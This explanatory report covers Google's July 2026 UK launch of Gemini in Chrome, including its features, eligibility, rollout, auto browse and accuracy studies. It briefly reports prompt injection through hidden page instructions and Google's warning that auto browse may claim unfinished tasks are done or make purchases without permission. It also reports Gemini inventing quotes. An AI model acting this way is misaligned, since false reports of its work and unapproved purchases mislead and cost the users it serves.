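# Gemini in Chrome for UK Desktop Users: The July 2026 Launch

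## What did Google launch in the UK on 14 July 2026?

Gemini in Chrome is an AI assistant built into Chrome, Google's web browser. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and answers questions about the web pages a person has open. On 14 July 2026, Google began releasing it to people in the UK who use Chrome on a desktop or laptop computer. Charmaine Dsilva, a senior director of product management at Google, announced the release on the company's blog in *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K* (Dsilva, 2026), describing it as "many of Chrome's latest AI features".

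Google brought the assistant to the UK after opening it to all desktop users in the US in September 2025 and then to more than 50 other countries, according to MacRumors' *Google Chrome's Gemini AI Features Roll Out to UK Users* (2026). "Desktop" here covers Macs, Windows computers and Chromebook Plus laptops (the better-equipped tier of laptops that run Google's own operating system), according to Li's *Gemini in Chrome rolling out to the UK*.

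Dsilva promised the features for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, "next month", meaning August 2026. It is unclear whether Google kept to that date, and no confirmation of a UK iOS release has surfaced. Thurrott's *Google Gemini in Chrome is Now Available in the UK* mentioned the iOS version on launch day, but as part of a general description of the product. Google still placed the UK iOS release a month away at that point. The July announcement gave no date for UK Android users. *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) announced on 18 August that the assistant was now available to all Android users in the US.

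### What a browser assistant is

A browser assistant is an AI chatbot that can read what the browser is displaying. An ordinary chatbot on a website cannot do this, because browsers prevent websites from reading the contents of other tabs. Someone who wants its help with a long article has to copy the text and paste it into the chatbot. With an assistant built into Chrome, the person can ask in a panel beside the article, and Chrome supplies the text.

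The Gemini in Chrome assistant that Google launched in the UK in July differs from the Gemini website it already offered. Google's *Meet Gemini in Chrome* explains that people can open the website in any browser, including Chrome, but there they cannot share page content the way they can with Gemini in Chrome, or use Live, the mode for spoken conversation. Typing "@gemini" in Chrome's address bar also starts a chat with the website version. Gemini in Chrome opens from its own button or a keyboard shortcut, and Google says it becomes active only when the user opens it in one of these ways.

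### How it differs from AI Mode

Six weeks after the July launch, Google added a second AI product, AI Mode, to Chrome's address bar for UK users, as Cubbins (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI Mode hits Chrome address bars in the UK*. AI Mode is the conversational part of Google Search. The user types a question, gets a written answer instead of the usual page of links, and can ask follow-up questions. Google had introduced it to UK users of the search engine on 28 July 2025 (Budaraju, 2025, *Google Search*).

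Gemini in Chrome and AI Mode are easy to confuse because both let users share open tabs and create images. 9to5Google's *Google brings full AI Mode prompt box to Chrome address bar* (2026) described the address-bar version of AI Mode in February, before it came to the UK. A "plus" menu at the left of the bar let users attach an image, a file or their most recent tabs, or create images with Nano Banana, Google's name for its image models.

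AI Mode starts with a search, while Gemini in Chrome starts with the page on the screen and runs in a panel that stays beside it as the user reads. Google lists them as separate features in *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features*, which it published for American users. Removing the Gemini button does not affect AI Mode, whose shortcut can be hidden by right-clicking the address bar and unticking "Always Show AI Mode Shortcuts", a method reported on 9to5Google.

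### The features Google named

Dsilva's announcement is short, and the features in it come to nine:

- Gemini can summarise a long article or page.
- It can compare information across several open tabs, which suits tasks such as choosing between two products.
- Through Google Calendar, it can schedule a meeting while the user stays on the current page.
- Through Google Maps, it can look up details of a location.
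- Through Gmail, it can draft an email.
- It can answer questions about a YouTube video and, as MacRumors added, jump to a particular moment in one.
- It can remember the context of past conversations and use it to tailor later answers.
- With Nano Banana 2, Google's image model, it can alter a picture on a web page when the user types a description of the change.
- As safeguards, Google has trained its models to recognise known threats such as prompt injection (instructions that someone plants in a page, email or file to turn an AI system against its user), and Gemini asks for confirmation before it completes sensitive actions.

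Other accounts of the launch include features missing from this list. Thurrott mentioned "skills", which let desktop users save an AI task and run it again with one click. T3's *UK users just got Google Gemini in Chrome* listed voice control among its five main upgrades, and Google's documentation of spoken conversation elsewhere supports that addition.

T3 went further, telling its UK readers that Gemini could post to social media and buy products for them. Neither ability is in the UK announcement. The nearest match is auto browse, which lets Gemini click and type on websites to finish a task, but Google's product page describes it as a preview for paying subscribers in the US.

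### First use, step by step

The launch added an "Ask Gemini" button, with a sparkle icon, to the top right of the Chrome window. The first time users click it, they must follow on-screen instructions to opt in before they can start a chat, according to Google's help page *Use Gemini in Chrome*.

Engadget's *Google brings Gemini in Chrome to UK users* quotes the notice that new users see: "Google uses the content and URL of shared tabs." A shared tab is an open tab that Gemini may use for its answers. According to the notice, each new chat shares the current tab, and users can change this setting at any time. Someone who clicks through without reading the notice therefore agrees to share the page they have open whenever they start a chat.

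After that, Gemini opens in the side panel, a column next to the web page with a text box for questions. The panel appears on the right by default, but the user can move it to the left in Chrome's appearance settings or pop it out as a floating window (Android Authority, *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users*, 2026). The current tab is already shared. To share others, the user clicks "Add tabs", or types "@" in the text box and picks a tab by name, up to a limit of ten. A glowing underline marks each tab whose page Gemini is using. The user can stop sharing any tab, including the current one, from a list above the text box.

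Opting in also adds Gemini to the Mac menu bar or the Windows system tray and turns on keyboard shortcuts. Li noted that right-clicking on a web page now also brings up "Ask Gemini" in the menu. Users can remove the Gemini button from the toolbar by right-clicking it and choosing "Unpin".

Not everyone with Chrome can get this far. Google set out the conditions in a June 2026 version of its help page, a few weeks before the UK joined the list of supported countries:

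- The user must be 18 or over. In October 2026 Google's list of places where adults can use the assistant included the UK, along with separate entries for Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. The same page by then also had rules for under-18s, such as a bar on Live and on the microphone, which implies that Google lets teenagers in somewhere. It does not show that UK teenagers are among them.
- The computer must be a Mac, a Windows machine or a Chromebook Plus, with the latest version of Chrome. Linux is not on the list.
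- The user must sign in to Chrome with a Google account. The assistant does not work in Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode.
- A work or school account needs one thing more, since the employer's or school's administrator has to enable access first.
- The device must use one of about fifty supported languages. English is one, as are Polish, Bengali and Gujarati. Welsh is not.

UK users do not need a paid subscription to use Gemini in Chrome. In the US, Google at first limited the assistant to subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra, its paid AI plans, but it dropped that restriction well before the UK launch.

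Some people who met every condition may still not have seen the button in July, because Google releases the assistant gradually. Location can also prevent the button from appearing. Google advises restarting the browser and switching off any VPN, which can make a computer appear to be in another country. It also warns that Chrome may keep using an old location after a trip abroad, so the problem could affect a UK user just back from the Republic of Ireland, which is not on the supported list.

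### Reception and use

The technology press covered the launch within hours, mostly by restating Google's list of features. The articles differed much more in tone than in content. Payne's (2026) *Gemini in Chrome officially lands in the UK*, on the specialist site Chrome Unboxed, was the most enthusiastic and called the end of constant tab-switching the product's "real superpower". T3 was nearly as positive. Engadget was more reserved, remarking that the integration "doesn't sit well with everybody" and that Gemini was not the most popular AI assistant. Both Engadget and MacRumors told readers how to remove the button, which suggests they expected some readers not to want it.

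Very little of this coverage was based on using the product. Android Authority's reporter did try it, asking Gemini to compare gaming laptops across open tabs, and got a clear summary of two machines and a suggestion of which was better value. This result is favourable, but it is limited evidence because the reporter does not say whether they checked the summary's specifications or prices against the pages.

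Several reports made stronger safety claims than Google had. Dsilva wrote that the models "are trained to recognize known threats". Payne wrote that they recognise and block them, and that a confirmation step will "always" appear before a sensitive action. Android Authority also used "always". Dsilva's text contains neither "block" nor "always". Training a model to recognise known attacks doesn't establish how often it will succeed, or what will happen with an attack nobody has seen before.

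Thurrott covered the launch as a business move. OpenAI had just announced that it was closing ChatGPT Atlas, the AI browser it had released for the Mac the previous October, and moving web browsing into its ChatGPT desktop app. Google was instead adding its assistant to a browser that, by Thurrott's account, already had billions of users. Thurrott asked whether Google still needed a separate Gemini app for the Mac.

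The launch coverage includes little reaction from ordinary users. In the comments under the MacRumors article, one reader thought the feature was cool and might try it, while another was grateful for the removal instructions and called the launch an attempt to "ram slop down my throat". The first comment had three votes and the second had one, which is too little evidence to judge British opinion.

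Google's announcement included no usage figures for the UK or for the countries that already had the assistant, and neither did the launch-day reports. Thurrott's "billions" refers to people who use Chrome, and so to how many could one day see an Ask Gemini button. The launch material gives no way to estimate how many people in the UK have clicked it, opted in and come back a second time.

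## How does the UK version differ from the American one, and why did it come later?

The largest difference is auto browse, which lets Gemini operate websites for paying subscribers in the US and is not available in the UK. Otherwise, desktop users in the two countries have much the same assistant, but Americans got it almost ten months earlier. Google did not explain the wait when it announced the UK launch, and the reasons reporters have suggested concern the EU.

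### How auto browse works

Google launched auto browse in the US on 28 January 2026 as a preview for subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra, its most expensive AI plans. Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026) covered it the same day. In *The new era of browsing*, Parisa Tabriz, Google's vice president for Chrome, presented the feature as a step beyond autofill, which enters saved addresses and card numbers into forms. Google's testers had used it to schedule appointments, collect tax documents, get quotes from plumbers and file expense reports. In a more elaborate example from Tabriz, a user planning a party starts with a photo of the style they want. Gemini identifies the items in it, searches for similar ones and adds them to a shopping basket, keeping within a budget and applying discount codes.

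Google sets out the procedure for a computer in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*:

1. The user clicks "Ask Gemini", types a description of the task and submits it.
2. Gemini shows a plan. Google asks the user to check that Gemini has correctly understood the request, the page and any personal details. Gemini chooses which websites to use, and it may share the user's personal information with them.
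3. The user approves the plan by clicking "Start Task".
4. Gemini works through the task in a tab that carries an auto browse icon. If it needs the user, a notification appears at the top of the browser.
5. Before certain actions, Gemini should stop and ask for confirmation. These include sending a message, submitting a form, scheduling an event and opening a site that holds highly sensitive financial or health data.
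6. Gemini may hand some steps back entirely, such as making the final payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. The user clicks "Take over task", completes the step and then clicks "Give back task" so that Gemini can continue.

The user can also take over at any time, or end the task by clicking "Stop" or closing the tab. If a site requires a login, Gemini asks for permission to use Google Password Manager, which signs in without giving Gemini the password.

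AI Pro subscribers can request up to 20 of these tasks a day and AI Ultra subscribers up to 200. Google also limits how many tasks can run at the same time but does not publish the number. Auto browse does not work in spoken Live chats or in Gemini in Chrome on an iPhone or iPad.

Google says only that Gemini "aims to" ask before the actions in step 5, and it calls the whole feature experimental. It warns that Gemini may click the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in a basket, report a task as finished when it isn't, or buy something without permission, even though payment is one of the steps Gemini is supposed to hand back to the user. Hidden instructions on a malicious page can also misdirect Gemini. Google tells users that they are responsible for whatever Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, and that watching it work is their most important protection. Having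 to watch makes the feature less convenient, at least for tasks where an error would cost money.

### Whether UK users have it

UK users did not have auto browse as of early December 2026. Dsilva's July announcement did not mention it. Google's Chrome product page, *Help right where you need it*, lists the feature as available to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in India and the United States, though another line on the page still lists only the US. India gained access in October, as Cubbins (2026) reported in *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*.

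In the most recent change, on 3 December, Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, announced that subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan could now use auto browse too, for example to fill in a multi-page form. In *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, McNeal (2026) noted that Google sells AI Plus in more than 160 countries and territories but was extending the feature only in the US and India, and said it was unclear whether Google planned to add other regions. Neither Bank's post nor McNeal's report mentions a daily limit for AI Plus.

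An AI Pro subscription therefore does not give UK residents auto browse, but most of the world lacks it too. Canada, Australia and Japan all got Gemini in Chrome before the UK, and Google's product page does not list any of them as having auto browse. Its absence from the UK is thus weak evidence of a specifically British or European obstacle.

Google introduced auto browse in January, in a post by Tabriz, and included it in *The latest AI news we announced in January*. American subscribers had therefore been able to use it for five and a half months before people in the UK got the basic assistant. PPC Land, a trade publication covering online advertising, wrote on 14 July that Google had introduced auto browse that day, in a post that appeared within hours of the UK announcement. This mistake led it to present the side panel as new in July too, and to call the UK the "second national market"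 for Gemini in Chrome, although Google had already released it across several continents.

### Gemini Spark

Gemini Spark, Google's separate agent for longer tasks, gained the ability to work through Chrome in July. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) explained in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that, with the user's permission, Spark could now use auto browse to act using the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords. For example, it could schedule viewings for flats the user had saved, or research flights and begin a booking. It would hand sensitive steps such as payment back to the user. Google released the Chrome connection in the US first and said it planned to add other regions, but gave no dates.

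In the same post, on 30 July, Google opened Spark itself to AI Pro subscribers in more than 160 additional countries, but not in the UK. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026), published on 9 September, listed the excluded markets as Switzerland, Nigeria, the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). That list came from PPC Land, which calls for some care given its mistake over auto browse, but the article also stated directly that Spark was unavailable in the UK. Google had given no reason. The Next Web complained that European subscribers were paying the same as Americans for plans that Google promoted with a feature they could not use.

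Spark's absence from the UK is a stronger sign of a regional obstacle than auto browse's absence. Google has limited auto browse to two countries, but it released Spark very widely and still excluded the UK, two weeks after launching Gemini in Chrome there.

### Smaller differences

American users also have the assistant on Android phones, but there is no release date for the Android version in the UK. AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US can also use auto browse on those phones, as Sood (2026) reported in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*. India got the Android version in October.

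Google's regional announcements differ, which may or may not reflect differences in the product. When Google launched the assistant in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, it offered paying desktop subscribers Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that tailors answers using data from services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube. Dsilva left Personal Intelligence out of the UK announcement and mentioned only that Gemini could remember past conversations. Google told users in Asia-Pacific that they could "draft and send" emails, but told UK users only that they could draft them. These posts are only a few paragraphs long, so an omission does not prove that a feature is missing.

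### The rollout, date by date

Google extended Gemini in Chrome in stages over almost fourteen months:

- On 21 May 2025 it began offering the assistant to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the US who used Chrome in English on Windows or macOS. It had announced this in *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*, at its I/O developer conference. MacRumors' *Everything Interesting Google Announced at I/O Today* (2025) dates the announcement to 20 May, with the release to start the next day. The cheaper of the two plans cost $19.99 a month.
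- On 18 September 2025 Google opened it to all Mac and Windows users in the US who had their language set to English.
- On 2 October 2025 Google began adding Workspace accounts, which employers and schools manage. In *Use the Gemini in Chrome AI browsing assistant, now generally available* (2025), it restricted these to adults in the US, and to English.
- On 28 January 2026 American users got the side panel and image editing, along with support for Chromebook Plus laptops. Auto browse arrived for subscribers on the same day.
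- On 11 March 2026 Google released the assistant in Canada, India and New Zealand and added more than 50 languages, as D'Silva (2026) announced in *Expanding Chrome's AI experiences to India, New Zealand and Canada*. (This is the same Charmaine Dsilva who announced the UK launch, as Google's blog spells the name both ways.)
- On 20 April 2026 it reached Asia-Pacific, a date that 9to5Google's *Gemini in Chrome rolling out to Asia Pacific* (2026) confirms. Google named Australia, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam in *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in Asia Pacific*.
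- On 10 June 2026 Latin America, Africa and the Middle East followed. Google announced this in *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in Latin America*, and Dent (2026) covered it that day in *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East*. Google told business and school customers about the expansion on 16 June, in *Gemini in Chrome expands to more languages and regions* (2026).
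- On 14 July 2026 it reached desktop users in the UK.

Google released the desktop and iPhone versions together in each of its three earlier expansions outside the US, except in Japan, where there was no iPhone version. In the UK, it released only the desktop version at first.

Because the UK launch came later, users there never had the weakest versions. In May 2025 the assistant could do little more than explain or summarise a web page. It gained tab comparison that September and image editing the following January, so UK users got all of these features at once.

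### Why the UK waited

Google has said very little about why the UK version came later. In March, D'Silva promised to expand "into even more regions and languages throughout the year", which fits a gradual release but does not explain the order. Google gave no reason in the July announcement.

A gradual release may account for much of the wait. The four expansions outside the US came roughly five to seven weeks apart, and the UK launch fits that schedule. Companies often release software region by region to find faults before more people depend on it. But this doesn't explain why the UK came near the end. Language cannot be the reason, since the assistant worked in English from its first day. Canada and New Zealand had it four months before the UK, and by June it was available in dozens of languages and in most of the world outside Europe. This order suggests that something about Europe,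 or about the UK in particular, held Google back.

The assistant was also unavailable in the EU in June. That month, WireByte's *Gemini in Chrome Expands* (2026) attributed this to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which it said required a highly secure version of the product that would keep users' data inside the EU. This overstates the law, which restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU but permits them under certain conditions.

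The UK launch also casts doubt on this explanation. The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, and the two versions remain very similar, although Parliament has since amended the UK's. If the text of the GDPR had made Gemini in Chrome impossible to offer, Google should have had the same problem in Britain. Google has also released other AI features in Europe that handle private material, including the voice tools for Gmail and Docs subscribers that The Next Web described in September.

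Data protection could still have played some part. Regulators can enforce similar laws differently, and Google might have satisfied the British regulator sooner. A browser assistant also raises harder questions than a voice tool in Gmail, since the page it reads could be a bank statement or a medical record. But WireByte gave no evidence that either factor affected the timing. It did mention that some users had found the assistant in Canary, an experimental version of Chrome, and took this as a sign that Google might release it in EU countries later.

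The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) may better explain the difference between the UK and the EU. It places obligations on the largest technology platforms, including Google's, and can require them to give competitors access to functions they would otherwise reserve for their own products. It came into force after the UK left the EU and has never applied in the UK. A company might prefer to hold back a new feature if it expected to have to share it with rivals.

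Apple has publicly given a reason of this kind. According to The Next Web, it decided not to launch its rebuilt Siri assistant in the EU with iOS 27, and blamed demands that rival assistants get the same system access as Siri. Google has made no such statement. It has agreed with the European Commission to let rival assistants on Android reach comparable functionality by July 2027, which The Next Web mentioned as context for Spark's absence. That article was about Spark and Android phones, and none of the reporting has confirmed that the same reasoning applies to Gemini in Chrome on desktop.

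The DMA also doesn't explain why Spark was missing from the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria, where the law doesn't apply. Nigeria's case is especially hard to explain by European regulation. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the UK's own rules for powerful technology firms, but Google has not cited them as a reason for delaying either product.

The DMA can't have directly delayed Gemini in Chrome in the UK either. It could have done so indirectly if Google first planned a single European release, then separated the UK from it when the EU launch looked distant. That would explain why an English-speaking country came after Vietnam and most of Latin America, but it is a guess, and Google has published nothing to confirm it.

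## How does Gemini compare tabs, and how reliable are its answers?

When a user asks Gemini to compare tabs, Chrome sends the question and the content of each shared page to a Gemini model, which writes one answer from all of it. It is hard to say how often that answer is wrong. In a large 2025 study, journalists found significant accuracy problems in about a fifth of Gemini's answers about the news, but they tested the chat app, not the browser panel, and Google has since released newer models.

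### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone is choosing between three hotels and has each hotel's page open in its own tab.

1. With Hotel A on the screen, the user clicks "Ask Gemini". Chrome shares that tab by default.
2. The user clicks "Add tabs" and selects the pages for Hotels B and C. These can be in different browser windows, and Google does not count the current tab towards the limit of ten.
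3. The user types a question, such as "Which is cheapest for two nights with breakfast?"
4. Chrome supplies the content and addresses of the three pages. These join the question in the model's context, which is the text the model can use at once. Earlier messages from the same chat take up part of the context too.
5. The model writes its answer a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything in the context. The answer appears in the side panel.

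Gemini compares the tabs in step 5. It has to find the right figure on each page, match it to the right hotel, work out whether it covers one night or two, and do the sums. Nothing in this process guarantees that a number in the answer matches the number on the page.

The set of shared tabs can also grow during a chat. In the June version of its help page, Google told users that any tab they opened from a shared tab, or from the chat itself, would be shared as well. If the user followed a link from Hotel B's page to its restaurant, Gemini would get the restaurant page too. The later version, which lists the UK, leaves this sentence out, so it is unclear whether Chrome still works this way. The list of shared tabs above the text box shows what Gemini has. (Users can separately delete or turn off the record that Google keeps of their Gemini activity.)

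### What Gemini can read in a tab

Google tells users that Gemini uses the "page content" of a shared tab, but does not explain on its help page how much of a page that covers. Many websites show some information only after the visitor takes an action. A hotel may show its final price only after the guest has picked dates, and a shop may load ten reviews and require a click to see the other two hundred. If Chrome has not loaded the information, the tab does not contain it, and Gemini cannot click through to find it without auto browse.

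A picture that Google published on 12 November shows how hard it is to tell what Gemini has read. It illustrates Google's short guide to the side panel, *Get quick answers from Gemini on any website* (2026). As Rijo (2026) describes it in *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews*, the picture shows a shop's page for a sleeping bag, with the panel beside it suggesting questions about the bag's weight and filling. The page's "Additional Details" fields are closed. The user has typed a request to summarise the reviews, although the page shows no rating or number of reviews.

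The picture suggests that Gemini can read text the user has not opened, but Rijo thought the shop page was probably a mock-up, so the picture doesn't prove it. A real user would get a paragraph about "the reviews" and might have no way to tell how many of them Gemini had read.

Users can at least direct Gemini to one part of a page, which could help with a crowded price table. *Gemini in Chrome can now see exactly what you're looking at* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported in June that Google was releasing a "Select from screen" tool for this. Google did not mention the tool when it launched the assistant in the UK three weeks later.

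### Why sharing a Google Doc can share all of it

Gemini normally depends on what the tab contains, but when a user shares a page from Google Docs or another Google Workspace service, it may get the material directly from the user's account. Google says this lets Gemini refer to an entire document and not only "what's available within the tab".

Someone with a 40-page contract open at page 2 can therefore ask about the notice period and get an answer from page 31. This should make summaries of long documents more complete. It also means users can share text that isn't visible on their screen. A manager who wants help with the wording of an opening paragraph might also give Gemini the salary table at the end.

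This can happen even if the user has never connected Workspace to Gemini. Connecting it is a separate step that lets Gemini use more of the person's own content, such as other files. Google says only that Gemini "may" go to the account, so users can't assume that it will. A summary of a long document might therefore cover only part of it, and users can check by asking about something near the end.

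### Which model writes the answers

Google has not said exactly which model now serves the panel in the UK. In the July announcement, Dsilva named only the image model.

The side panel probably runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash or something close to it. The best evidence is the sleeping-bag picture, in which the panel's model selector reads "Flash", the name of Google's line of faster and cheaper Gemini models, but gives no version number. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a specification page for developers. Rijo also described the panel as built on Gemini 3, which is consistent with this.

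Google has since brought out a newer generation, Gemini 4, and put it into other products:

- On 13 October it gave AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers one of these models in the Gemini app, as announced in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026).
- In November it introduced three more, named Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen, which EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) listed.
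- It made Hydrogen the default in AI Mode for all users, as Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported on 12 November.

Google's picture of the side panel, published on the same day as Southern's report, shows "Flash" in the selector. The use of Gemini 4 in AI Mode does not mean that the side panel uses it too.

Google's help page says users can change the model by clicking its name in the panel's text box, but this may no longer be true for everyone. In October Google removed the choice from people who use the Gemini app without paying, leaving them with only an automatic setting, as Li (2026) reported in *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels*. It is unclear whether Google made the same change in Chrome. The November publicity picture shows "Flash" where the app would show "Auto", which suggests that at least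 some people can still choose in the panel. But the picture is weak evidence of what a British user without a subscription will find.

The pages being compared are unlikely to exceed Gemini's input limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens of input, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer documentation. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Eleven articles of 3,000 words each would come to about 44,000 tokens, or 4% of the limit. The panel may have a lower limit than the one Google gives developers, but it would have to be far lower for a few hotel pages to fill it. Even if all the pages fit, the model may still pick the wrong figures from them.

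### Three hotels, two nights

A small constructed example shows how much a single misread figure can matter. One guest wants to stay for two nights and have breakfast both mornings. The three pages show these prices:

- Hotel A costs £120 a night, including breakfast.
- Hotel B costs £105 a night, plus £12 for each breakfast.
- Hotel C costs £230 for both nights, and its page shows no price for breakfast.

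Hotel A costs 2 × £120 = £240. Hotel B costs 2 × (£105 + £12) = £234. Hotel C costs £230 without breakfast, and its total with breakfast is unknown.

The right answer is that B is £6 cheaper than A, and that C can't be ranked without knowing what it charges for breakfast. C is the cheapest if breakfast is included or costs less than £2 a morning, and the most expensive if it costs more than £5. At Hotel B's breakfast price of £12, the stay at C would cost £254.

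The table shows what happens to the ranking if Gemini makes one of four plausible mistakes.

| How Gemini treats the prices | Hotel A | Hotel B | Hotel C | Ranking, cheapest to dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | £240 | £234 | £230 plus breakfast | B, then A; C unknown |
| Counts breakfast at C as free | £240 | £234 | £230 | C, B, A |
| Leaves out breakfast at both B and C | £240 | £210 | £230 | B, C, A |
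| Takes C's total as a nightly price | £240 | £234 | £460 | B, A, C |
| Takes A's nightly price as the total | £120 | £234 | £230 | A, C, B |

The last mistake is the easiest to catch, because a hotel at half the price of its rivals looks suspicious. Counting Hotel C's breakfast as free is much harder to spot, because the sums are correct. A user who glanced at the hotel's tab to check the £230 figure would find it there and might book.

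A mistake can also leave the recommendation unchanged. If Gemini takes C's total as a nightly price, it still names B as the cheapest, which may be correct, but it has ruled out C, which could cost less. If it leaves out breakfast, B is still the cheapest, but the gap between B and A grows from £6 to £30. That could matter to a guest who would pay £6 more for a better location but not £30.

Users can make such mistakes easier to spot by asking a more specific question. They could ask for the total for two nights with breakfast, a table with each price as the hotel's page gives it, and "not shown" wherever a page gives no price. Gemini could still fill in the table wrongly, but the user could check it against each hotel's page.

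### What the EBU and BBC found in 2025

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) provides the most detailed figures on Gemini's accuracy. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out the study with the BBC.

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They chose the questions from real searches by their audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not try to trick the assistants. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own articles where possible. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions wrongly attributed to the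 broadcaster. A problem counted as "significant" if it materially affected the answer.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of all answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its 675 answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

This 76% is a poor guide to the side panel because most of it came from sourcing problems. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, including claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources. To answer a news question, the chat app had to search the web, choose pages and match each claim to its source. When people share a tab in Chrome, they have already chosen the source and have it in front of them.

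The accuracy figures are more relevant, and on these Gemini was no worse than its rivals. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. Some of these errors also came from searching for sources. At the end of May 2025, for example, Gemini named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. A user who shared a recent article about Pope Leo would have given Gemini the right fact.

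In other cases Gemini had the right page and misreported it. It told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. It also told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, when the new law banned selling and supplying them. Gemini could also make such mistakes about a shared tab. The overall accuracy figure combines such mistakes with errors from old or badly chosen sources, so it isn't a measure of how often Gemini misreads a page.

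Quotations were another weakness. Of the 290 Gemini answers that included a direct quote, 20% had significant problems with the quote's accuracy, compared with 4% for Copilot. Some quotes were reworded, and others appeared to be invented. One example was a description of Hungary's then prime minister, Viktor Orbán, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", which did not appear in the source Gemini cited.

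The BBC's own results are closer to what a British user would get, since they exclude answers in other languages. Between an earlier BBC test in December 2024 and this one, the share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, and the share lacking important context fell from 36% to 5%. The share with significant sourcing problems barely changed, at 47%. The second test covered only 237 answers, about 60 for each assistant. With so few, the 25% could easily be ten points too high or too low, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 46%.

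That was a big improvement in six months. The broadcasters tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google had moved on to 3.5 Flash by June 2026 and 3.8 Flash by September. Current models may well make fewer mistakes, but the EBU does not appear to have repeated the study.

It also found that the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had failed to give "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'" and had tried to fill the gap with explanation. Hotel C's page doesn't give a breakfast price, so the user needs Gemini to report that the price is missing, but the older model was bad at reporting when it lacked an answer.

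### Newer tests of chatbots

Two more recent tests give a somewhat better picture of chatbots in general, though neither involved a browser panel.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its first report on the project, covers 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact called the results mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes gave old information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Some also described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it. Full Fact's summary does not single out Gemini.

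Gemini could easily make the mistake about the four nations when it summarises a page in the side panel. A page about prescription charges or school admissions may be written for readers in England and mention this only once, near the top. If Gemini leaves that line out of its summary, a reader in Scotland or Wales gets the wrong rule even though the page is correct. Full Fact's test can't show how often this happens, because the chatbots it tested answered questions rather than summarising a page the user had supplied.

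A chatbot can also get a question wrong one day and right the next, as the report's title suggests. Full Fact saw only a handful of clear failures of this kind, but one good answer from the panel does not prove that it will handle the same comparison correctly next time.

NPR, the American public radio network, ran the other test with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in August in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had actually shelled it, and every chatbot caught the error.

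This is encouraging for people who ask leading questions, such as "Why is Hotel C the best value?" when they haven't checked that it is. But famous propaganda claims are easier to catch than a user's mistaken assumption about a hotel's breakfast charge, because other sources have often debunked the propaganda already, while nobody will have published a correction to the user's assumption.

None of these studies tested whether Gemini can compare several pages that a user has supplied. A good test would ask the panel the same questions about real pages many times and count the errors against a list of correct figures drawn up beforehand. It would also include pages with missing prices, to see whether Gemini pointed out that they were missing. Android Authority used the panel to compare laptops, but made only one request. Neither Google's UK announcement nor its help page gives an error rate.

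### Which answers to check against the page

In BBC research cited by the EBU, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, rising to almost half of those under 35. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links it gives, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

Checking an answer is much easier in Chrome than in a chat app. Some journalists in the EBU study needed several hours to check one answer, partly because they had to track down its sources. When Gemini compares tabs, the sources are already open, and users can find a price or a name in seconds with Chrome's search function. In the small print of its product page, Google tells users to "check responses".

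A few kinds of answer deserve this effort most:

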